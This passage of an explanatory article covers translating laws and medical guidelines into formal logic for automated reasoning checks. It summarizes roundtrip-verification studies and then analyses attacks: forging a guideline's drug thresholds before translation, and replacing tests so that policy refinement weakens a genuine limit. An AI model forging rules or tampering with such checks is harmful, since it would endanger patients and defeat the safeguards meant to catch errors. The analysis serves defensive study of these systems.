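A wrong translation could corrupt a rule without any attacker, so several researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate a law into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent, which doesn't require a correct translation to compare with. If the two versions aren't equivalent, a model looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times.

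They tested 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The table shows how often the two logical versions agreed:

| Rules and translating model | Before repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | Same as previous column |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | Same as previous column |
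| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

These rates measure agreement, not accuracy. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the two logical versions can agree on the same mistake. A good first translation also fails the test if a later step goes wrong. One of the researchers, who didn't see the solver's verdicts, compared 25 translations with the original laws. Of the 14 that had passed the test, 13 were fully faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had a detail wrong, such as a limit or the rule's scope.

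The sample is small, but it suggests that the models usually get the general meaning right. The remaining errors still matter because a wrong limit or scope is enough for the drug X attack to work. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the rules they couldn't repair often had exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another variable. Translating a rule with an exception back into English could reverse its meaning, and dependent thresholds often lost the dependency. A guideline that sets a different kidney limit for older patients has this structure. The method also translates each rule separately, so it can miss an exception in another section.

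A correct answer doesn't prove that the logic behind it was faithful. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five language models on questions about real contracts. The models were most accurate when they reasoned in formal logic themselves, but they misread the logic, added assumptions that the contracts didn't contain, and gave plausible answers without running the solver. An actual solver was more conservative because it accepted only conclusions that strictly followed.

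*FOL-Proof* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee. It uses linguistic analysis to derive possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation only if the translation is logically equivalent to one of them. It abstains if the analysis is inconclusive. The guarantee assumes that a person would accept every derived reading.

All these methods compare a translation with the original text. If the guideline wrongly gives a limit of 15, a faithful translation will also give 15 and would pass even a perfect test.

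### When the policy is false

Automated Reasoning checks test only whether an answer follows from the given facts and rules, not whether those facts and rules are correct. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the checks don't protect against prompt injection and validate their input as given. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

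A false rule can do more damage than a false claim of this kind, because the system enforces it. Suppose an attacker has changed both of drug X's limits to 15 before AWS's software translates the guideline. For the patient who scores 20, the system now marks "give drug X" valid and can supply a proof that cites the forged rule. If the chatbot correctly answers "withhold", perhaps because it was trained on the real limit, the system marks the answer invalid. The feedback that normally helps a chatbot correct its mistakes would then push it toward the wrong answer.

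*VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, gives the agent the translated rules to guide its reasoning, instead of using them to check the finished answer. A false rule in that system could affect the answer from the start.

Comparing the logical rule with the guideline would reveal an attack that changed only the rule. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that helps with this comparison by linking each rule to the sentences that support it and scoring how well they match. AWS generates the report when it creates a policy from a document, so a hospital would need to make a fresh comparison after any later edit. If the attacker changed the guideline before the translation, the forged rule would match its source and could get a perfect score.

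The system offers some protection if the attacker changes the guideline after the translation. Each numbered version of a policy is fixed, so the checks would still use the original limit of 30. If an agent read the forged guideline and answered that a patient who scores 20 can have drug X, the checks would mark that answer invalid. This protection would end when someone imported the new guideline and deployed the result, so a good time to compare the two versions on the 1,000 patients and have a pharmacist review the 40 changes is before deployment.

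The tests need protection too. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a feature that works out what changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. A test stating that a patient who scores 20 must not receive drug X could help expose or even repair a forged minimum score of 15. But if an attacker replaced that test with one stating that the same patient may receive the drug, the software might lower a genuine minimum of 30 to make the test pass.
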